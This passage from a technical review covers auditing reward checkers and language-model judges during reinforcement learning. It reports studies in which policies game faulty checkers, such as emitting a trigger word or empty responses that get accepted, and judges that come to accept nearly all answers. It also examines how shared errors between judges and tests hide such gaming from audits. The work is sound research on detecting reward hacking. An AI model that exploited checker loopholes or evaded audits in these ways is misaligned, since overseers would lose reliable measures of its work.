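The policy never exploited the last trigger, which was fairly rare and associated with wrong answers, so the policy learned to solve the problems without it. A different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python". The checker's false-accept rate stayed at zero for that model, and the model's accuracy rose much as it would have with a perfect checker. A false-accept rate therefore depends on both the checker and the policy, and a rate measured on one policy may not hold for another.

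The rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers at the start of training is also a poor guide to how much it will harm the policy. In one comparison, one version of a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced less accurate policies.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a better predictor of which kind of empty or irrelevant response a policy exploits first when the checker is a language model that has the reference answer. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind by how often the checker accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. The checker's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six of those runs.

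Higher overall accuracy did not prevent exploitation. Of two related checkers, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in one of three. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a bad response that the checker accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. An audit made up of easy tasks could miss the problem. These runs started from policies that Lyu and colleagues had deliberately trained to produce such responses occasionally. Policies without that training did not exploit the checkers within 300 steps.

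### A trusted check every ten steps

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with the correct one at regular intervals. In the runs that would otherwise have stalled, using the correct checker for one step in ten kept accuracy rising, though more slowly than using it throughout. In a run that would otherwise have collapsed, using it for one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, while using it for one step in two prevented the collapse.

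Even then, the faulty checker's false-accept rate usually rose to 1. The policy learned to produce the trigger alongside sound reasoning. The faulty checker therefore passed everything, and the policy learned only from the training steps that used the correct checker.

This experiment is the closest to a periodic audit, with the faulty checker acting as the judge and the correct one as the auditor. But the correct checker helped by supplying the reward, which an audit's checker never does. An audit would have recorded the collapse without slowing it, unless somebody stopped the run. The correct checker was also perfect, and the errors it had to expose were planted in simple arithmetic.

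When the faulty checker accepted near misses, its false-accept rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, so a team that audited every 100 steps would have missed the rise while it was happening. The experiment also shows that a policy can become accurate while its judge comes to accept everything. Agreement would then follow the policy's accuracy.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, audited an actual judge during training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a key, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. A hidden answer matcher measured accuracy. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge's false-accept rate rose from 65% to 91%. Zhou's figures imply that the judge's agreement with the matcher fell from about 48% to 27%, so an audit against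 the matcher would have easily caught the problem.

The answers were whole numbers, which a program can match reliably. Other judges would have been less reliable. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that took no part in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Zhou also deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning at length. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 percentage points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, two of the five runs showed no inflation.

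### Weak tests that did little harm

The planted errors show what can happen, but not how often gaps in an ordinary test suite lead to it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Two groups of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One group used the roughly three original tests per task as the reward, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data.

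The weak tests raised training reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with the stronger ones. But on held-out tasks, the policies trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points more accurate, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the small difference doesn't mean that training failed.

False accepts did not become noticeably more common either. Among the attempts that the weak tests rewarded, the share failing the stronger tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no increase. The evidence is good for one of them, but for the other, a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

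Zhang also classified all 2,821 of these apparent false accepts under written rules and found that only 47.6% contained wrong code. In the rest, the stronger tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a particular convention or timed out. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang refined the rules. The estimates for the other two models were 45.4% and 62.8%. An auditor who treated the stronger tests as the truth would have estimated the weak tests' error rate at roughly twice its real value.

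Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it to look for gaps in the checker. Untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs. False-accept rates predicted from sixteen attempts per task before training had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates.

The difference from the "python" run is probably that no single habit worked everywhere. A response containing "python" passed on every arithmetic problem, but a program that slips through one MBPP task's tests is usually no use on another task. On the task with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 of the programs confirmed as wrong were different. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they also earned the same reward, so training had no reason to prefer the wrong one. (In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, though, every program that passed had failed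 the stronger tests.)

This result is encouraging for audits that use ordinary unit tests, because a stable checker error makes a trend easier to interpret. But the models were small and the tasks were short. Agents working on large projects have more ways to pass without solving the task, and training on a judge's reward may favour different mistakes from training on the tests.

### Stronger policies and less visible mistakes

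A checker's error rate could also change because the policy becomes more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

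This result is about judges, since the Qwen model had no reference answer, and it compares different models instead of following one through training. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that checkers with a reference also get worse during training. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so more convincing reasoning can't change its result. A test suite might get worse if a stronger policy's remaining bugs appear only on unusual inputs.

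An improving policy can raise its judge's agreement with a perfect answer key even as the judge gets much worse at rejecting wrong answers. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers throughout, but its rejection rate for wrong ones falls from 68% to 17% while the policy improves from 50% to 90% correct, agreement rises from 81.5% to 87.2%.

Zhang provides rare direct evidence on whether judges miss the same faults as tests. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read programs that had passed the weak tests, without running them. When the programs came from the small trained models, GPT-5.6 rated a correct program above a wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 89–90% of the time. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged programs it had written itself, the figure was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as badly on another frontier model's programs,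 so bias towards its own work is not an obvious explanation.

Zhang warns that the two sets of programs are not directly comparable. If the stronger tests wrongly rejected many of the frontier models' programs, even a good judge would score poorly. Still, the results suggest that a judge can correct a weak test suite's errors while the policy is weak, but may share more of those errors as the policy improves.

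Gupta and Joshi cite measurements from a training run on medical questions with a weak judge. As training went on, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

### What a change in agreement can mean

A team cannot identify the cause of a change by logging the run more thoroughly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a checker's training record cannot reveal which accepted responses are wrong. The record contains the responses, the verdicts and anything computed from them, all of which would be the same whether an accepted response was correct or wrong. The argument also applies to work that both the judge and the checker accept in an audit, because both verdicts would be the same even if the work were wrong.

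The team therefore needs some fresh judgments of correctness, and the type of agreement or disagreement that has grown tells it which items to grade:

| What has grown | Possible cause | What fresh grading would find |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, checker fails | The policy is fooling the judge | Mostly wrong work |
| Judge accepts, checker fails | The checker rejects a new format or method | Mostly correct work |
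| Judge rejects, checker passes | More wrong work gets past the checker | Mostly wrong work |
| Judge rejects, checker passes | The judge no longer recognises correct work | Mostly correct work |
| Both accept | The policy has improved | Nearly all correct work |
| Both accept | Judge and checker miss the same errors | A growing share of wrong work |

The last two rows are the easiest to neglect because there is no disagreement to investigate. But carefully grading a small sample may be enough to tell them apart. In the earlier example of hidden decay, the share of wrong answers among those that the checker and the judge both accept rises from 1.5% to 27%. In a sample of 50 such answers, a grader would expect to find about one wrong at the start and 13 or 14 later.

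Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The false-accept rate rose quickly in Egashira and colleagues' runs, so a team that intends to intervene should also measure both kinds of error during training. Rescoring saved attempts can expose changes in the judge as well as in a matcher's configuration.

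## Auditing a judge when the checker can be wrong

Adjudication, or blind grading by a qualified person, can separate a judge's mistakes from a checker's, but it takes people's time, so a team has to choose which items to grade. Most teams would start with the items where the judge and checker disagree.

### Grading the agreements too

In the thousand-task example, a person who graded all 161 disagreements would find the judge wrong on about 60. A team that stopped there would estimate the judge's accuracy at 94.0%, one point too high, because the judge made another nine or ten mistakes that the checker also made.

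The gap is small only because the errors in that example are independent. In the hidden decay case, the judge comes to accept the same wrong solutions as the checker. The two disagree on only 57 tasks, and the judge is wrong on half of those. Grading only the disagreements would put the judge's accuracy at 97.2%, but its true accuracy is 77.0%.

The team therefore also has to grade a random sample of the agreements. Suppose a grader examines 100 agreements and finds no mistakes. If a share *q* of all agreements were shared errors, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is 3.0%. The team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the agreements are shared errors. In the thousand-task example, that is 25 of the 839 agreements, so the judge's true accuracy is at least 91.4%.

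A clean sample doesn't show that there are no shared errors. In the example, about 30% of samples would miss all nine or ten shared errors. Under hidden decay, though, a sample of 100 agreements would contain about 21 of them. After a clean sample, the upper limit on the rate of shared errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of items graded, so it takes about 300 clean agreements to get the limit down to 1%. These should come from different tasks, since several attempts at one task can exploit the same gap in its tests.

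The team also has to weight the results. It grades every disagreement but only about one agreement in eight, so each shared error in the sample represents about eight in the full set. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe methods that combine a few trusted labels with many less trusted ones in this way. These methods require no assumption about how the less trusted labels err, because the researcher controls which items receive a trusted label.

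Agreement among many judges does not remove the need for this sample. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the questions, so the reference is debatable in some cases.

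Adjudication depends on the grader being right. If graders make mistakes on 3% of items, they can't show that shared errors are rarer than that. Adjudication is also slow for large programs. At an hour per patch, reviewing 161 disagreements and 100 agreements takes more than six working weeks.

Some tasks don't specify enough to determine whether a patch is correct. *SWEPatchTest* gives an example from the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a user listed several addresses under one setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses after the fix. A test written by a language model ignores the order but requires an error if the list is empty. The issue mentions neither the order nor empty lists. A grader who had to call each patch correct or wrong would be inventing a requirement, so the grading form needs an option for cases that the task leaves open.

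### Correcting for known error rates

If a team has good estimates of the checker's error rates, it can also remove their effect by arithmetic. With *a* as the checker's false-accept rate, and with independent errors, the share of correct work that the judge accepts is

*s* = [P(both accept) − *a* P(judge accepts)] / [P(checker accepts) − *a*].

The work that both the judge and the checker accept includes some wrong solutions. Under independence, subtracting *a* times the share of work the judge accepts removes the wrong ones and leaves *ps*(1 − *a* − *b*), where *p* is the share of work that is correct and *b* is the checker's false-reject rate. Dividing by the denominator, which equals *p*(1 − *a* − *b*), gives *s*, so the team doesn't need to know *b* to find *s*. The same formula gives *c*, the share of wrong work that the judge rejects, with rejections in place of acceptances and *b*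 in place of *a*.

In the thousand-task example, both accept 54.95% of the work, the judge accepts 61% and the checker 65%. With *a* at 0.20, *s* is (0.5495 − 0.122)/0.45, or 0.95, which is the true value. Other assumptions about *a* give quite different answers from the same audit:

| Assumed false-accept rate of the checker | Corrected *s* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 88.8% |
| 15% | 91.6% |
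| 20% (true) | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 104.7% |

The last value is impossible, so a team that got it would know that its rate or its assumption of independence was wrong. A team that assumed 10% would get no such warning. Published data on SWE-bench Verified give values of *a* from about 13.5% to 36%, depending on whose extra tests one trusts, so a rate borrowed from the literature is not precise enough.

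Obradović asks how anyone could know a reference test's error rates, since measuring them seems to require a second reference test, which would need a third to measure its own. Doctors escape this regress by using evidence that is unsuitable for routine use, such as autopsies, biopsies and patients' responses to treatment. An auditor can do the equivalent by having a person grade a random sample of the policy's attempts.

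But a small sample may be more useful for scoring the judge directly than for correcting its score. Suppose a person grades 100 attempts and finds 60 correct and 40 wrong, 8 of which the checker had passed. The estimate of *a* is then 20%, with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. This uncertainty alone gives the corrected *s* a standard error of about 4.8 points, and adding more ungraded tasks doesn't reduce it. Estimating *s* directly from the judge's verdicts on the 60 correct attempts gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

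*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice. It describes a test to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a few human labels and many verdicts from a language-model judge. The test estimates the judge's error rates from the human labels and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, the test had less power than it would have had with exactly known error rates. When the judge was poor enough, the test also did worse than one using the 100 human labels alone. The correction is therefore most useful when the checker's error rates come from a large graded sample of similar work.

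A compromise is to restrict the rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. For the 8 of 40 wrong attempts that passed, the interval would be roughly 14% to 29%. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Intervals that miss the true rates introduce bias, while very wide ones make little difference.

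None of these refinements stops shared errors from biasing the correction. In the example, the checker and the judge both accept 8 wrong solutions. If they both accepted 20 but their individual error rates stayed the same, the formula would give an *s* of 97.7% and a *c* of 94.0%, instead of the true 95% and 90%. These figures look plausible, unlike 104.7%, but they are too high because the checker would have passed half of the wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the formula would subtract only a fifth of them.

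### Reporting a range

A team that cannot justify assuming that the judge's and checker's errors are independent can still bound the judge's error rate. If the judge and checker disagree on a share *D* of tasks and the checker is wrong on a share *e*, the judge's error rate lies between |*D* − *e*| and *D* + *e*. It is lowest when their errors overlap as little as possible and highest when the judge shares all of the checker's mistakes.

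| | Disagreement | Checker's error rate | Range for the judge's accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-task example | 16.1% | 11% | 72.9–94.9% | 93.0% |
| Hidden decay | 5.7% | 23% | 71.3–82.7% | 77.0% |

The range is useful in the second row, where measured agreement rose to 94.3%. The checker was wrong on 23% of tasks, so a judge that agreed with it that often must have shared most of the checker's mistakes. The team would see this only if it had measured the checker's error rate again. With the old rate of 11%, the range would be 83.3–94.7%, which excludes the true value.

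The range of possible accuracies for the judge can be too wide to be useful. The audit alone cannot rule out an accuracy of 72.9%, which would be alarming, or 94.9%, which would be excellent. The width of the range depends mostly on how often the checker is wrong. If it is wrong on 2% of tasks, as a good matcher for whole-number answers might be, the judge's accuracy is within two points of the measured agreement.

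Obradović derives the tightest possible ranges for *s* and *c* separately. In the thousand-task example, *s* lies between 78.3% and 96.6%, and *c* between 64.9% and 92.4%. The two rise and fall together, so a judge at the bottom of one range is also at the bottom of the other. If the checker's rates are known only approximately, the team calculates a range for each plausible pair of rates and reports every value that falls in any of those ranges. This method produced a range for *s* only 0.7 percentage points wide in one case when applied to data from an independent study of the rapid COVID-19 test.

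Further assumptions can narrow the range. Assuming that the judge repeats at least half of the checker's mistakes lowers the upper limit for *s* from 96.6% to 87.4%. In this example that assumption is false, and the narrower range excludes the true value of 95%. A team that adds the assumption should have a reason for it, such as knowing that the judge sees little except the output of the same tests.

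### Adding a third measurement

A team can't work out the error rates of two pass-or-fail measurements from their results alone. The results sort the tasks into four groups, which gives three independent percentages, but there are five unknowns: *p*, *a*, *b*, *s* and *c*. A third measurement raises the totals to eight groups and seven independent percentages, and adds only two unknowns. The team then has seven equations for seven unknowns and can estimate every error rate without anyone grading an item, provided that all three measurements err independently.

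The calculation uses the covariances between them. If the judge is measurement 1, the checker 2 and a second model 3, then

cov(1,2) × cov(1,3) / cov(2,3) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* + *c* − 1)².

The right-hand side contains only the judge's error rates and *p*. To find *p*, the team also needs the share of items that all three accept. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well, so the team has to assume that the measurements are better than guessing.

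Another language model is the obvious choice for the third measurement, but also the one most likely to break the independence assumption. Suppose *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.85 for the judge and 0.70 for the second model, and the checker's corresponding value, 1 − *a* − *b*, is 0.75. If the two models share 20 more mistakes in the thousand tasks than independence would produce, the formula gives 0.91 for the judge and 0.70 for the checker, even with the correct *p*. The extra shared mistakes make the models agree with each other more often, so the formula attributes too much of their disagreement with the checker to the checker's errors.

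Egami and Shin weaken the assumption by requiring independence only among items that have the same true label and similar observed features, such as difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. A hard item that misleads every model then does no harm if the features include its difficulty. They also recommend using models from different families and prompts chosen at random. With four or more measurements, there are more equations than unknowns, so a team can test whether the assumptions fit the data.

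Passing that test does not prove independence. The method finds whatever hidden category best explains the verdicts, and if all the measurements mark the same polished but wrong solutions as correct, that category may be "looks correct". Egami and Shin regard their approach as a complement to trusted labels, for use where such labels are too hard to obtain.

More elaborate judging doesn't necessarily supply new evidence. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested a system in which one agent assesses a solution, a second turns the assessment into claims and a third checks them. They gave it pairs of solutions, one correct and one with a bug. It generated the same questions for both solutions in 76.6% of the pairs, and it picked the correct one in only 20.7% of all pairs. The same model picked correctly in 73.4% when asked directly. Aly and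 colleagues argue that a check needs evidence that is independent of the answer under review and that differs between the candidates. Running the code on a new input meets both conditions if the input exposes the bug.

### Audit items with more reliable labels

All these calculations are easier if the labels start with fewer mistakes. One approach is to screen the tasks first and collect many solutions to each. *SWEPatchTest* has 619 programming tasks with 27,749 patches labelled correct and 54,830 labelled incorrect, or about 45 and 89 per task. Its developers removed near-duplicates and kept a varied selection when a task had too many patches.

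Such a pool can show whether a judge recognises more than one kind of correct solution. In a task from the database Redis, a command receives large numbers in scientific notation, which it cannot read. One correct patch changes how scripts format numbers, and another changes the library that converts them. The two patches share almost no text, so a judge that mainly compares patches with the developers' fix might reject one of them.

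But "correct" in this pool means that the patch passed the official tests. The language model and human reviewers who screened the tasks kept 110 of the 113 in DeepSWE, the benchmark on which the TestJack audit rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. TestJack may have been too strict, but the screening can't have removed many weak tests from DeepSWE. The pool's patches also come from many models, so a judge's error rates on them may differ from those on a single policy's patches.

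*SWEPatchTest*, which evaluates tests written by coding agents, shows the risk of having a model write the checker. On average, tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If 60% of an audit's patches were correct, a perfect judge would agree with these tests about 66% of the time. It would agree about 74% of the time with tests by Claude Opus 5, which accepted more of the correct patches. The tasks were hard, and runs that produced no clear result counted against the tests, so results might be better on a typical project.

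Other labels are correct by construction, such as those for the equivalent rewrites of mathematics answers and for HumanEvalFix, which Aly and colleagues also used. HumanEvalFix consists of short functions into which people wrote bugs by hand. One permitted input on which a solution fails is enough to show that it is wrong, and anyone can run the code to confirm the failure. Showing that a solution is correct is harder, but if a function takes two integers from 0 to 255, a program can test all 65,536 possible inputs.

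Constructed items may not resemble the policy's work. Difficulty alone can change a judge's score greatly. In the experiment by Aly and colleagues, the judge that was asked directly picked the correct solution in 94.3% of easy pairs and 45.1% of hard ones. An audit that uses small planted bugs could therefore give a high score to a judge that fails on the policy's real mistakes.

A team can also repair its checker as it finds errors. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) group a checker's recurring mistakes and write a rule for each group, with examples and counterexamples. A rule becomes code only if rerunning the checker on 5,000 saved examples produces no new mistakes. A rule may return no verdict when it does not apply. With these rules, the checker's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 91.3% to 93.1%. The saved examples protect only against mistakes like those they contain,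 and only if their labels are correct.

### Models that check the tests for models

Language models now do much of this cleaning. They wrote the extra tests in SWE-ABS, scored the tasks in *SWEPatchTest* and helped OpenAI find broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If models tend to overlook the same faults, a test suite that a model has cleaned will still contain faults that a model judge also misses, and the audit will count these shared errors as agreement.

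There is strong evidence that models share errors. The errors of the nine judges in Kohli's study had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges would never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when given the correct answers.

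Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses and found them 91–93% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. But the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A team could therefore have a weaker model of another kind look for faults too, although it would also raise more false alarms.

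Both studies measured errors in judging text, which is a different task from searching for a missing test. A model that proposes a test produces something others can check. If a patch crashes on a particular input, it does so regardless of any model's verdict, and a person can decide whether the task permits that input. Human review of these findings protects the audit well against the model's false alarms.

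It does not catch faults that the model never flags. To estimate how many remain, people have to examine a random sample of the tasks that the model did not flag. By the earlier arithmetic, finding no faults in a sample of 100 would limit the share of faulty tasks to about 3%. Items with labels that are right by construction offer another check, because those labels don't depend on any model's judgment.

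People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less so. By the same measure, Kohli finds that human annotators provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the reference was the majority view of human annotators. Two reviewers who work separately are still better than one, especially if they don't see the model's explanation before they decide.

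### What to report about the checker

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for checkers that supply rewards in training. Most of it suits audits as well, with some additions for the comparison with a judge. An audit report should state:

- the checker's name, version and settings, and the share of items on which it returned no verdict;
- the rule it was supposed to apply, since, as Zhao and colleagues point out, 1 + 3.14 may be an acceptable answer for 1 + π in an applied problem but not in an exact one;
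- who or what wrote and screened the tests and answer keys, and whether any of the models involved is related to the judge;
- the checker's false-accept and false-reject rates, given separately and with intervals, on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training;
- how many disagreements and how many agreements people graded, how the team chose them, and how many it could not decide;
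- the number of tasks that both accepted, that both rejected, that only the judge accepted and that only the checker accepted.

Reporting the four counts in the last item takes one line and lets a reader redo the audit under other assumptions about the checker's error rates.
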